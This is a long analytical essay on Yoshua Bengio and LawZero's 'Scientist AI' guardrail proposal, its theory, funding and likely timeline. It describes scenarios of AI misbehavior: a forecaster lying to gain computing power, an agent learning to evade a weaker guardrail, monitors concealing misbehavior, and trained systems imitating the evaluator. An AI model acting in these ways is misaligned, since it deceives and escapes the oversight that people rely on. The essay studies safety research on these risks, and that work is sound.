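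Bengio gave 80,000 Hours an example of what this rule is meant to prevent. A system rewarded for making accurate forecasts indefinitely could lie now to get more computing power later, or to make the world easier to predict.

The rule may slow development because it forbids reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world, and leading language models learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. It probably still allows rewards for correct proofs, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on what anyone does with it. The paper doesn't establish how much of today's reasoning training the rule would allow.

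The first planned use is the guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without an action, and blocks the action if the difference is too large. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. For example, a rise in risk from 1% to 2% is an increase of 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the action.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that would cause harm despite the guardrail:

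$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized networks with about the same loss, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny, because a dangerous network would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect $C$ to be small because no part of the training signal directly favors such networks. They concede that nobody can compute either number in practice.

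The bound applies at every stage of training, so it doesn't require the network to have reached the posterior. A poor approximation would make the Predictor less useful, but the argument that it has no hidden goals could still hold. However, that argument depends on starting from a random network, so developers would lose the guarantee if they started from an existing language model, which would save most of the expense.

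The theorem also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, which may be the more likely way for a guardrail to fail. The paper illustrates how rare a dangerous Predictor might be with a hypothetical mental health chatbot that has 100 users and 100 critical moments per user. If the guardrail had a 1% chance of wrongly approving each message, and the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly approving all 10,000 messages would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A network that had never learned why a certain kind of message is harmful could make the same mistake with every user, and the chance of that might be much closer to 1%.

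### What the paper leaves unfinished

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization and say that they don't provide a completed algorithm. They also require that the training loss be zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior and that it not depend on consequences, but they give no formula for it. By comparison, researchers could write the loss for prior-fitted networks in one line in 2021 because they could simulate as much data as they needed.

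The paper also assumes that the true explanation of the data is among the candidates. This is more plausible than usual because the candidates include anything people can express in language, mathematics or code, with shorter explanations given higher prior probability. Such a broad set largely resolves the old concern about misspecification, but the system must search an enormous space of explanations.

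The accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. One of them is that the Predictor will almost never be confident when the posterior is not. The proof is short because it assumes the hard part, that with enough training the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. The paper shows what would follow from a good approximation but doesn't estimate how much computation one would take, so it can't be used to predict when the Predictor will be ready.

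### The objection from intractable posteriors

Bengio and colleagues themselves ask why anyone should trust a system that only approximates the posterior, especially when real data are finite, changing and sometimes manipulated.

On safety, they reply that an approximation error doesn't give the system a reason to try to influence the world. Errors should show up as a higher loss or greater uncertainty, and operators can respond by being more cautious. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden goals.

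On accuracy, they reply that the errors shrink with more data and computing power, and that the Explainer reduces them further when the system answers a question. Operators can also leave a safety margin. Suppose a guardrail should block any action with at least a 5% chance of harm, and its estimates are almost always within 3 percentage points of the posterior. Blocking every action with an estimate of 2% or more would then catch nearly all the actions it should block.

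A margin protects against small errors but not rare large ones. In the earlier example of a missed hypothesis, the system estimated the chance of harm at 1% when the correct figure was 45.5%, so the guardrail would still allow the action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some questions. They expect such questions to become rarer among those that users typically ask. But that expectation is about averages, and the most dangerous questions may be unusual.

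Their other safeguard is to have the system decline to answer when it is unsure, which requires it to recognize its own errors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would give a confidence interval with each probability and that he has a recipe for training it to do so. The July paper still lists a tool for estimating the error in the guardrail's risk estimates as future engineering work.

### Bengio's case for a short timeline

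In the interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that building Scientist AI is "not something that's going to take a decade." His main reason is that little has to change. Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural networks as today's leading models, the same raw data and the same basic training algorithm, with a new objective and a new data format. If companies find better network designs or ways for models to keep learning after training, Scientist AI can use them.

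Bengio also compared the new objective to ordinary pretraining, which is known to work at very large scale. He expects training to take about as much computation as it does for a language model of the same size. Running a guardrail as capable as the system it monitors would roughly double total computation, though he thinks a model specialized in predicting harm could be smaller.

This is a good argument that hardware and network design won't be the obstacle. It is weaker for the training objective, where the difficulty of Bayesian inference now lies. Progress on the objective may also be hard to measure, because a Scientist AI prototype, like the language models trained as flow networks, could do well on benchmarks without approximating a posterior.

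Bengio qualified his optimism by saying that the guarantees require training from scratch and that a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has. He therefore wants to start with smaller demonstrations to persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to fund one.

| Version | Starting point | Do the guarantees apply? | What Bengio said about cost or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
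| Fine-tuned guardrail | Existing language model | No | Could happen "quickly," given enough staff |
| Small demonstration model | Random network, under 10 billion weights | Only if training meets the other conditions | Affordable for LawZero, but not competitive |
| Full-scale Predictor | Random network | Only if training meets the other conditions | Billions of dollars |
| Agent built on the Predictor | Random network | Bengio expects so, but the July paper doesn't cover it | May take "more years than months" |

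For the small demonstration, LawZero would test whether its model is more honest than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, and just as capable. For the fine-tuned version, researchers would check whether deceptive behavior declines as training continues.

Even a successful small demonstration would be far from the frontier. By the earlier estimates, training a model with 10 billion weights would take about 1/330 as much computation as training GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

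Bengio said in the interview that when his team at LawZero fine-tuned open language models on almost anything, the models' scores on benchmarks fell, probably because developers had tuned the models to those benchmarks. If a model's scores drop after Scientist AI training, researchers will need a way to tell whether it has really become less capable.

### Money, experiments and the 2027 date

*Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025. LawZero (2025) said the Gates Foundation's grant would support work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. In April 2026, Bengio still estimated total philanthropic funding at about US$35 million, but he was negotiating with several governments and expected to have hundreds of millions "pretty soon."

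That forecast was roughly right. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), the money will help pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, built with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C. This should cover the small models and fine-tuning experiments, but it is well short of the billions that Bengio said a full-scale model would need.

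There is still little public evidence that the method works. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the July paper, mentions proposed experiments but reports no results. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental study, which tested whether existing language models notice when someone disturbs their internal activity. They did, often with perfect accuracy, but this isn't evidence about whether a Predictor can approximate a posterior. The page omitted the July paper, so it wasn't a complete record of LawZero's work.

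Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine excerpt from a book of ideas for 2027, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products that year and that the system will first be used as a guardrail. The excerpt doesn't describe the products or their training. Given LawZero's budget and Bengio's order of priorities, they are most likely to be small models or fine-tuned versions of existing ones. Even an on-time demonstration in 2027 could therefore show little about when a full-scale Predictor will be ready.

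### Doubts about the method and its timing

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised several doubts that bear on the schedule. One was whether a model trained on verified facts from mathematics and the hard sciences would be any good at psychology or geopolitics, or would just answer "I don't know" to everything. Bengio replied that the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1 in such cases, as it should when it doesn't know.

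An overly uncertain guardrail is safer than an overconfident one, but it could still be useless. If it estimated a 30% chance of harm for every unfamiliar action and its operator blocked anything above 5%, the AI system couldn't do any new work. Companies would probably raise the threshold or switch the guardrail off.

Wiblin also recalled an old worry that a system that only predicts will learn more slowly than one that can act and run experiments. Bengio answered that a good predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, so developers could build a separate system on top of it to choose experiments and use the guardrail to rule out harmful ones. The Predictor could also learn practical skills from records of what other agents did. But the system that chooses experiments would belong to the agentic stage of the plan, which Bengio expects to take longest.

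Bengio thinks that Scientist AI could become more capable than current models, because it would have to break its reasoning into statements that it can check and keep consistent. Wiblin was skeptical, since the companies would presumably be investing in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that they didn't yet understand the proposal, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The mathematics was published in July 2026, so the companies' response from now on will be more informative. The competitive pressure may persist for years, and extra funding for LawZero won't remove it.

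Wiblin also challenged Bengio on priorities. He pointed out that if current practices carry a 50% risk of disaster and patching the worst problems would reduce it to 10%, eliminating the remaining risk would be worth only a quarter as much as the patching. Bengio said that the world should do both, since his approach needs only a fraction of what the companies spend. Wiblin's best guess was that patching is more likely than not to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but he didn't consider those odds good enough.

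The most serious doubt about timing is that Scientist AI will arrive after the decisions it is meant to influence. Wiblin expected companies to hand AI research over to AI systems that monitor themselves, and worried that the companies might be too busy to notice good results from LawZero. Bengio conceded that they might not pay attention and that he couldn't guarantee the work would be finished in time. His answer is to produce something useful at each stage, starting with a rough guardrail that companies can add to their existing monitors while work on the stronger version continues.

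That makes the plan less dependent on a single deadline, but the version that could arrive soonest lacks the guarantees. A guardrail fine-tuned from an ordinary language model may inherit some of the problems that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. Tests would have to show its value compared with the monitors that companies already use. Wiblin suggested that even a less intelligent monitor could help, because one built differently is less likely to conceal misbehavior by the system it monitors.

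Bengio agreed but accepted that a much more capable system could evade a weaker guardrail. An agent trained with reinforcement learning might find situations that the guardrail gets wrong, especially if it could learn from past rejections. His long-term solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, which would take about as much computation as the leading models of the day. Until then, LawZero or its partners would have to keep improving the guardrail as the systems it monitors improve.

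## What the successes share and whether Scientist AI shares it

LawZero's list of papers includes no results from a trained Predictor, so the best evidence about its prospects is the record of related methods, which the table compares. A "correct training pair" here is a problem together with the true value of whatever the method infers. Labeled photographs aren't correct training pairs for methods that infer a network's weights, because nobody knows the true weights.

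| Method | What it infers | Size of that object | Source of correct training pairs | Main rival | Gain over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sampling | All the weights of an image network | Hundreds of thousands of numbers | None | Deep ensemble | One point of accuracy on normal images, but a six-point loss on damaged ones |
| Deep ensembles | Several good settings of all the weights | Millions of numbers per network | None | One network | 18.7% errors instead of 22.2% on ImageNet, but no clear gain over a well-chosen larger network |
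| Variational and Laplace fine-tuning | The weights of an adapter | About 6 million numbers | None | Temperature scaling | At most 0.05 in log-likelihood (Laplace) |
| TabPFN | Missing labels in a table | One label per row | Invented tables | Tuned gradient-boosted trees | Better predictions on small tables, in seconds instead of hours |
| Gravitational-wave inference | Properties of a merger | 15 to 21 numbers | A physics simulator | Conventional sampling | Nearly the same answer, usually much faster |
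| Text samplers | A missing passage or chain of reasoning | A few words to a long solution | None, only a score for each finished text | Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Higher accuracy on several tasks, with little evidence about the posterior |
| Scientist AI | Whether a statement is true | One probability per statement | Measurements, program runs and proofs, but nothing for contested claims | The most capable language models | No results yet |

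TabPFN and gravitational-wave inference are the clearest successes, and they share five features. Developers can generate unlimited examples with correct answers. The output is a prediction or a short list of numbers rather than billions of weights. One training run serves many later problems. The established method is slow or has an obvious weakness. An independent check exposes errors. We can't tell from two cases which of these features matter, so it helps to look for counterexamples.

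### Cases that break the pattern

Synthetic examples are not essential. TabDPT, a rival of TabPFN, learned from real tables, and *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that this approach can be competitive. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) reports that further training on real tables improved TabPFN v2 on 29 small datasets. Real tables also provide correct answers, because a developer can hide a column and train the model to predict it. So developers need a large supply of problems with known answers, whether real or synthetic.

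A large supply of examples isn't enough. Mittal and colleagues trained networks on simulated pairs with the right prior, but the results were poor when the target was a posterior over a small neural network's weights. The examples also have to resemble the problems that users bring. Prior Labs reports that its most accurate version of TabPFN-3.5 won 96% of comparisons with the best conventional method on TabArena, where the test rows resemble the training rows. On BeyondArena, which includes new groups and later time periods, it won 79%.

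Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes, both at default settings. On one test function with 40 inputs and 1,600 training examples, the Gaussian process's typical error was 0.8% of the standard deviation of the answers, while TabPFN's was 17.3%. On a different function, with 10 inputs and 400 examples, TabPFN's error was 10.5% and the Gaussian process's was 33.7%. Gaussian processes did best when their built-in assumptions suited the function, so a narrow prior that fits can easily beat the broad one TabPFN learned from millions of tables.

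When the simulator is wrong, a slow sampler that runs long enough still finds the wrong model's posterior, which at least has a clear meaning. But according to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), an amortized network can deviate from that posterior, and its output may not match any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

Output size matters less than it appears. Deep ensembles improved networks with millions of weights, and text samplers generate whole chains of reasoning. The small networks on which Mittal and colleagues failed had far fewer weights, but their posteriors had a huge number of equivalent peaks. The parameters of a black-hole merger each have a distinct physical meaning, which rules out most of this duplication.

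Some methods also succeeded without reusing each trained model much. The ATLAS physicists trained their networks for a single measurement and got stronger evidence from the same collisions. Bayesian optimization refits its model after every experiment, which is worthwhile because each experiment takes much more time or money than the fitting.

The successful methods didn't always face weak rivals. Gradient-boosted trees had led on tabular data for about 20 years when TabPFN overtook them. Their specific weakness was that they start from scratch on every table, which hurts most when a table has few rows. Speed alone doesn't explain success either. The Gaussian process clearly beat TabPFN even though it took about 14 minutes and TabPFN took 5 seconds.

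The disappointing methods had independent checks too. Image benchmarks have always had held-out labels, and these mostly showed that Bayesian neural networks weren't worth the extra computation. A check lets developers find and fix faults, as Prior Labs did after BeyondArena exposed TabPFN's trouble with new groups. Text samplers mostly lack such a check, because their benchmark scores can rise without the samples matching the posterior.

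The supply of realistic problems with known answers is the best supported of the five conditions, because it also helps explain differences within a single method, such as TabPFN's improvement on new groups. Even this evidence is imperfect, because the network grew at the same time. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) makes a similar criticism of TabPFN v2, whose developers changed the prior and the architecture together.

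### Where Scientist AI resembles the successes

Scientist AI has the advantage of a small output. The Predictor returns one probability for one statement, much as TabPFN returns one prediction for one row, and doesn't need a posterior over its own weights.

Scientist AI would also run on ordinary hardware. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system. But ordinary hardware gives Scientist AI no advantage over language models, which run on the same chips.

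One training run would let the Predictor answer a huge number of questions, but this reuse differs from that of TabPFN and the gravitational-wave networks, which accept a new dataset as input without retraining. The Predictor's posterior depends on one dataset that stays fixed until the next training run, though users can add information to a question as context.

### No simulator, and a strong rival

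The single dataset is a bigger problem in training. TabPFN trained on many synthetic tables, each generated by a program that also supplied the answers. Scientist AI has only one dataset, drawn from the real world, and no program can label which contested statements about that world are true.

For contested claims, the Predictor would instead learn from how well a claim's truth helps explain what people said. In this respect it is closer to text samplers, which learn from a score, than to TabPFN.

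Developers could try simulating small societies, with facts, liars and honest mistakes, and training the Predictor on them. Bengio and colleagues suggest something similar, but only for teaching the Predictor how its published forecasts affect events. Simulated societies would help only to the extent that they resembled real ones, and a society is much harder to simulate than two merging black holes.

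Scientist AI also clearly differs from the successes in the competition it faces. Language models already forecast public events about as well as teams of professionals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word predictions, so the new format shouldn't make it less capable, but they haven't tested this. Even if they are right, Scientist AI would only match language models. Any advantage would have to come from questions on which the truth differs from what people say, and nobody can look up the answers to many of those. Temperature scaling gave much of the benefit of Bayesian adapters, and a simple fix to existing systems could likewise give much of the benefit of Scientist AI. For a guardrail, that fix might be a better-trained language-model monitor.

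Developers can independently check part of the Predictor's output by scoring its forecasts once the events have happened. The consistency tests that Bengio and colleagues propose wouldn't show whether the rest is correct, because a system that was consistently wrong would pass them.

### Whether proofs, program runs and measurements are enough

A defender of the design can answer that true labels are plentiful. Computers can produce an almost unlimited supply in mathematics and code by checking proofs and running programs. Instruments add measurements, such as the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. Medical studies and replicated experiments would supply more.

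This defence is fairly strong for a guardrail, which mostly has to predict observable events, such as a death or a data breach, and records of past harms can provide labels for these. Bengio and colleagues would also reserve a minimum share of training for questions about harm, so that rare dangers still influence what the model learns. Labels are missing mainly for unprecedented harms and for things nobody can observe directly, such as intentions.

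To help with contested claims, the labels have to teach the Predictor something that carries over from the fields that have them. Part of this is the relationship between the truth and what people say. Suppose economists agree on a claim and a million documents simply repeat it. Once the Predictor has inferred that economists believe the claim, the repetition contains no further evidence that it is true. Suppose also that the claim started with even odds, and that economists come to believe 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The correct probability is then

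$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.2}\approx 0.82$$

If economists come to believe 60% of false claims, it is only 0.60. The million documents don't show which figure is right. The Predictor would have to learn how reliable economists are from claims that someone eventually settled, or assume economists are about as reliable as experts in other fields.

The meaning of the factual form also has to carry over beyond the training examples. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* how this can fail. For example, a system trained to judge whether code is correct, with labels from an engineer who is right about every training example, could learn to report either whether the code works or what the engineer would conclude. Both policies get perfect scores in training and differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues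 prove that a training method that does not favor any fully capable system over another may produce the one that imitates the evaluator, and they write that their results also apply to Scientist AI.

The parallel isn't exact, because Scientist AI's developers would get labels for code by running it. The equivalent danger is that "X is true" comes to mean something like "a well-informed source would accept X." The two readings agree about nearly all proofs and measurements but differ where well-informed sources are wrong. As with networks A and B, both readings fit the labels equally well, so something else in the training has to distinguish them.

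Bengio and colleagues expect their training to favor the right reading, because a hidden second meaning would compress the data less well. This is a reasonable reply to the theorem, which shows only that imitation is possible. But "well-informed people believe X" is also a short explanation for many documents, and often a better one than X itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge they have only partly solved the problem.

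The choice of labels could make it worse. LawZero's examples of factual statements include not only measurements, program runs and proofs but also "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer." Treating well-established science as fact would supply many more labels in medicine and biology, but experts' judgments would decide some of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a system can learn to predict the mistakes an evaluator makes during training, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator.

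TabPFN's record is a reason for caution here, because it lost to conventional methods on new groups. Moving from mathematics and physics to politics is like moving from 20 familiar hospitals to a 21st, only much harder. TabPFN's developers could correct the problem because they had labeled tables from new groups. LawZero could run a similar test by withholding every factual label from a field with known answers, such as medicine, and checking whether the Predictor can still distinguish true medical claims from popular ones. Bengio and colleagues list cross-domain tests of this general kind among those a working system should face. Success would be much better evidence than a high benchmark score, although medicine probably has more in common with the labeled sciences than politics does.

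## How long other alternative methods took to reach the frontier

Scientist AI has no track record, so any forecast of its arrival has to rely on the records of other methods. Forecasters could use Bayesian deep learning alone, or the broader set of machine-learning methods that started as alternatives to the standard approach of their day. A few of these replaced the standard approach within a decade, one took a quarter of a century, and others still haven't done so.

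### Seven alternatives and their dates

In the table, "frontier use" means that the most capable systems of their kind rely on the method.

| Method | First paper | First competitive result | Frontier use | What unblocked it or holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks trained by backpropagation | 1986 | About 1990, on handwritten digits | 2012 | Unblocked by GPUs and a large labeled dataset |
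| Diffusion models for images | 2015 | 2020 | 2022 | Unblocked by a simpler training objective and captioned images |
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | 2017 | 2017, on translation | 2024 | Unblocked by better routing and training across many chips |
| State-space models | 2021 | 2023, on small language models | Partial, in hybrids | Weak recall of details; transformers kept improving |
| Text diffusion | 2021 | 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | Quality still behind the best ordinary models |
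| Capsule networks | 2017 | 2017, on handwritten digits | None | Slow on GPUs; no success on large images |
| Neuromorphic chips | About 1990 | Low-energy niche tasks | None | No training method that rivals backpropagation on GPUs |

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight affects a network's error. Within a few years of the 1986 backpropagation paper, networks could read handwritten digits, and banks later used them on checks. But the best computer vision systems relied on hand-designed features until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), researchers had discussed deep networks for decades, but many considered them computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant.

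Nearly all of the 26-year delay came before AlexNet won, and the change was quick after that. *Citations Are Late* (2026) tracks it across 35,265 computer vision papers. Between 2010 and 2019, the share using hand-designed features fell from 45% to 1%, while the share using deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step, produced poor pictures at first. In 2020 researchers found a simpler training objective that made the image quality competitive, and in 2022 DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion combined diffusion with language models and huge collections of captioned images.

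A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them, so the model can have far more weights without more computation per word. Routers tend to overuse a few of the networks, which leaves the others poorly trained. Google confirmed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used the design, though other companies may have adopted it earlier without saying so. The basic idea dates from 1991 and this sparse version from 2017, so the lag to Gemini 1.5 is seven years if the sparse version counts as a new method and 33 if it doesn't. Amortized inference is similarly ambiguous, because it can be counted as a new method or as the latest version of an old one.

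State-space models compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size, which saves computation on long texts but can lose details. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA, IBM and AI21 had released hybrids that combine them with transformer layers. The companies with the strongest models in 2026 mostly keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those models contain state-space layers. Text diffusion models fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. In 2025, one with 8 billion weights roughly matched an ordinary model of the same size, and a startup began selling fast diffusion models for code. No diffusion model had displaced the leading language models by the end of that year.

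Capsule networks, one of Hooker's examples of bad luck with hardware, never got far beyond small images. Neuromorphic chips imitate the electrical spikes of nerve cells and can save energy, but the leading AI systems still run on chips built to multiply matrices.

TabPFN took about three years to lead on small tables. This shows that the method can work, but these histories suggest that an early win in a narrow field is a poor guide to when a method will reach the frontier. Neural networks took another two decades to reach it after a comparable early success with handwritten digits, while diffusion models took only two more years after their first competitive images.

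### What studies of the lag have found

Few researchers have measured the lag systematically. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* compares six famous advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. On average, they came about 18 years after their key algorithms but less than three years after their key datasets. For example, GoogLeNet, which classified images at a near-human level in 2014, used a 25-year-old type of algorithm and a four-year-old dataset.

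Six successes are a small sample, and choosing the "key" algorithm and dataset for each took judgment. In the translation example, Google gathered the data in the same year as the breakthrough, so the lag was necessarily zero. But the pattern fits the evidence from TabPFN and gravitational-wave astronomy, where a large supply of suitable training problems mattered most. Scientist AI's equivalent would be a huge body of text converted into its two forms of statement. If progress depends mainly on data, the three-year period may not have started, because Bengio and colleagues haven't published a finished algorithm for the conversion.

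Smaller changes spread faster. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogs 36 innovations behind two leading open models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doesn't calculate a lag, but the median innovation in the catalog dates from mid-2022, about two years before the models came out. Multi-token prediction, a change to the training objective that has a model predict several upcoming pieces of text at once, spread even faster. Researchers published it in April 2024, and DeepSeek used a version of it that December.

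This supports Bengio's argument that a new objective can spread quickly if the networks, chips and raw data stay the same. But DeepSeek could see whether multi-token prediction helped by checking the benchmarks it already used. Those benchmarks would not measure Scientist AI's main benefit, honest probabilities about things nobody can check. The catalog also contains only innovations that developers adopted, and 29 of the 36 came from industry. A nonprofit like LawZero would have to persuade companies to use a method they didn't invent.

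*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found a similar concentration. Google, OpenAI and Meta had developed most of the innovations it identified in the ten largest publicly documented language models.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that even a breakthrough may spread slowly, because developers have to adapt new algorithms to existing hardware, infrastructure and conventions, and because some innovations help much more at large scale than in small experiments. That second problem could hurt LawZero, because the demonstration it can afford would have fewer than 10 billion weights. A disappointing result might mean that the method doesn't work or only that the model was too small. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) concludes that the time from research to product varies widely, can run to decades and is hard to predict.

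### Laplace's rule and its two answers

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of failures into a forecast. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes at the start that every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The chance of $m$ more failures in a row is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

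so the chance of at least one success is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Success here means that a leading developer relies on an explicit approximation to a Bayesian posterior in a frontier system. If the record starts with MacKay's 1992 paper, there were 34 years without success through 2025, and the chance of success within the next three years is $3/38$, or 8%. If it starts with the first prior-fitted networks, from December 2021, there were four full years without success, and the chance is $3/8$, or 38%.

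The two calculations use the same rule and the same lack of success, and differ only in the reference class. The case for 1992 is that Scientist AI has the same goal as earlier Bayesian methods and needs to approximate a similarly intractable quantity. The case for 2021 is that amortized inference trains an ordinary network and avoids the posterior over weights, where most of the earlier effort failed. The rule doesn't determine which reference class to use, so the forecast depends almost entirely on that judgment.

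There is also a technical problem with dividing time into trials. With months instead of years, the four-year record gives 42% instead of 38%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, fix this with a formula for continuous time. After $T$ years without success, the chance of success within $t$ more is

$$\frac{t}{T+t}$$

By December 2026, 34 years had passed since 1992 and five since the first prior-fitted networks. The corrected formula again gives 8% and 38%.

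The rule is still biased toward new ideas. If the record starts with the July 2026 paper on the Predictor, which is five months old, the formula gives an 88% chance of frontier use within three years, because the design has had so little time to fail. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. That warning applies much more to the count from 2021 than to the count from 1992.

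### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, traces the bias to the rule's assumption that a project has a 50% chance of succeeding in its first year. Davidson, who was forecasting human-level AI, replaces this with a lower chance, $1/N$, chosen from the history of similar projects. In the simplest version of the method, the chance of success within $m$ years after $n$ failures becomes

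$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Setting $N=2$ gives Laplace's rule again. Any choice of $N$ implies an even chance of success within the first $N-1$ years. The table applies the formula to the two starting dates.

| Even chance of success within | Chance in three years, counting from 1992 | Counting from the first prior-fitted networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Laplace's rule) | 8% | 38% |
| 7 years | 7% | 21% |
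| 19 years | 5% | 12% |
| 75 years | 3% | 4% |

Diffusion models and sparse mixture-of-experts each took seven years. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies with a median of 75 years, but most of them were probably much harder than a new way to train a network. The starting date matters less when the expected difficulty is higher. With an expected wait of 19 years, the two starting dates give 5% and 12%, a much smaller gap than 8% and 38%.

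### Survivors, money and a moving target

Estimates based only on methods that reached the frontier make the expected wait too short, because of survivorship bias. Three of the seven alternatives reached the frontier, after 26, 7 and 7 years, or one for every 13 years. The other four have gone a combined 55 years or so without reaching it. Including those years gives three successes in about 95 years, or one every 32.

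If we assume a constant rate, the chance that a given method reaches the frontier within three years is 20% counting only the successful methods and 9% counting all seven. Counting state-space hybrids as a success raises the 9% to about 12%. These figures are probably too high, because all seven methods are well known and most abandoned methods are forgotten.

Rising investment, by contrast, raises the estimate. Davidson also tried counting researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, which raised the estimates for human-level AI by a factor of two to four. For example, if researchers have put 3,000 years of work into Bayesian deep learning since 1992 and will add 600 in the next three years, the continuous formula gives $600/3{,}600$, or 17%, about twice the result from calendar years. The public funding that LawZero won in September 2026 is a reason to make some adjustment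 of this kind.

But investment in rival methods is growing too, and a method reaches the frontier only if it is useful compared with the best systems of the day. This makes the frontier a moving target, unlike human-level AI. For example, the main attraction of state-space models was their speed on long texts, but in 2022 some of the researchers behind them also published FlashAttention, which made transformers faster without changing their results.

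The experiments needed to convince developers are also getting larger. Barnett estimates that the compute needed for a typical innovation has risen about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. The original multi-token prediction experiments took about $4\times10^{23}$ operations, more than six times the earlier estimate for training one network with 10 billion weights. But about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog needed no more compute than training GPT-2, so limited compute doesn't rule out an important contribution.

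Laplace's rule also assumes that the chance of success never changes, and AI is now changing that chance in some fields. *Measure is unceasing* (2023) set up a test of the rule on 206 mathematical conjectures, using only the time since someone proposed each one. For the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, a Millennium Prize problem since 2000, the rule would have given about a 4% chance of a solution in 2026. An AI system solved it that year in 88 hours. One 4% event is weak evidence against the rule, but AI also solved many other long-standing problems within months, which a rule based only on elapsed time could not have predicted.

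For these reasons the rule gives only a starting estimate, which should change with evidence about Scientist AI itself. If Scientist AI passed a test in a field whose factual labels LawZero had withheld, that would justify raising the estimate a lot. There are no published results so far, so there is little evidence to update on.

### How much time is there?

The answer depends on whose forecast of the frontier is right. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel's view changed partly because AI already does much of the work at leading companies. According to Patel, METR, an independent evaluation organization, found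 that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

Ege Erdil, who helped correct Laplace's rule and now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. They disagreed mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself rapidly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data.

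A seven-year lag counted from the July 2026 paper would bring Scientist AI to the frontier in 2033, after Patel's date but well before Erdil's. That would also fit Bengio's forecast that building the system won't take a decade. With a 26-year lag, like that of neural networks, Scientist AI would arrive after both Patel's and Erdil's dates.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success also depends on the time available. Over the 14 years to 2040, it is 29% counting from 1992 and 74% counting from the first prior-fitted networks. With an expected wait of 19 years, the figures are 21% and 38%. Erdil's median is therefore much more favorable to Scientist AI than Patel's, but it doesn't make success likely under the more cautious assumptions.

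LawZero also can't safely plan around 2040. Erdil also gave a chance of about 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. No method in the table went from first paper to frontier use that quickly.

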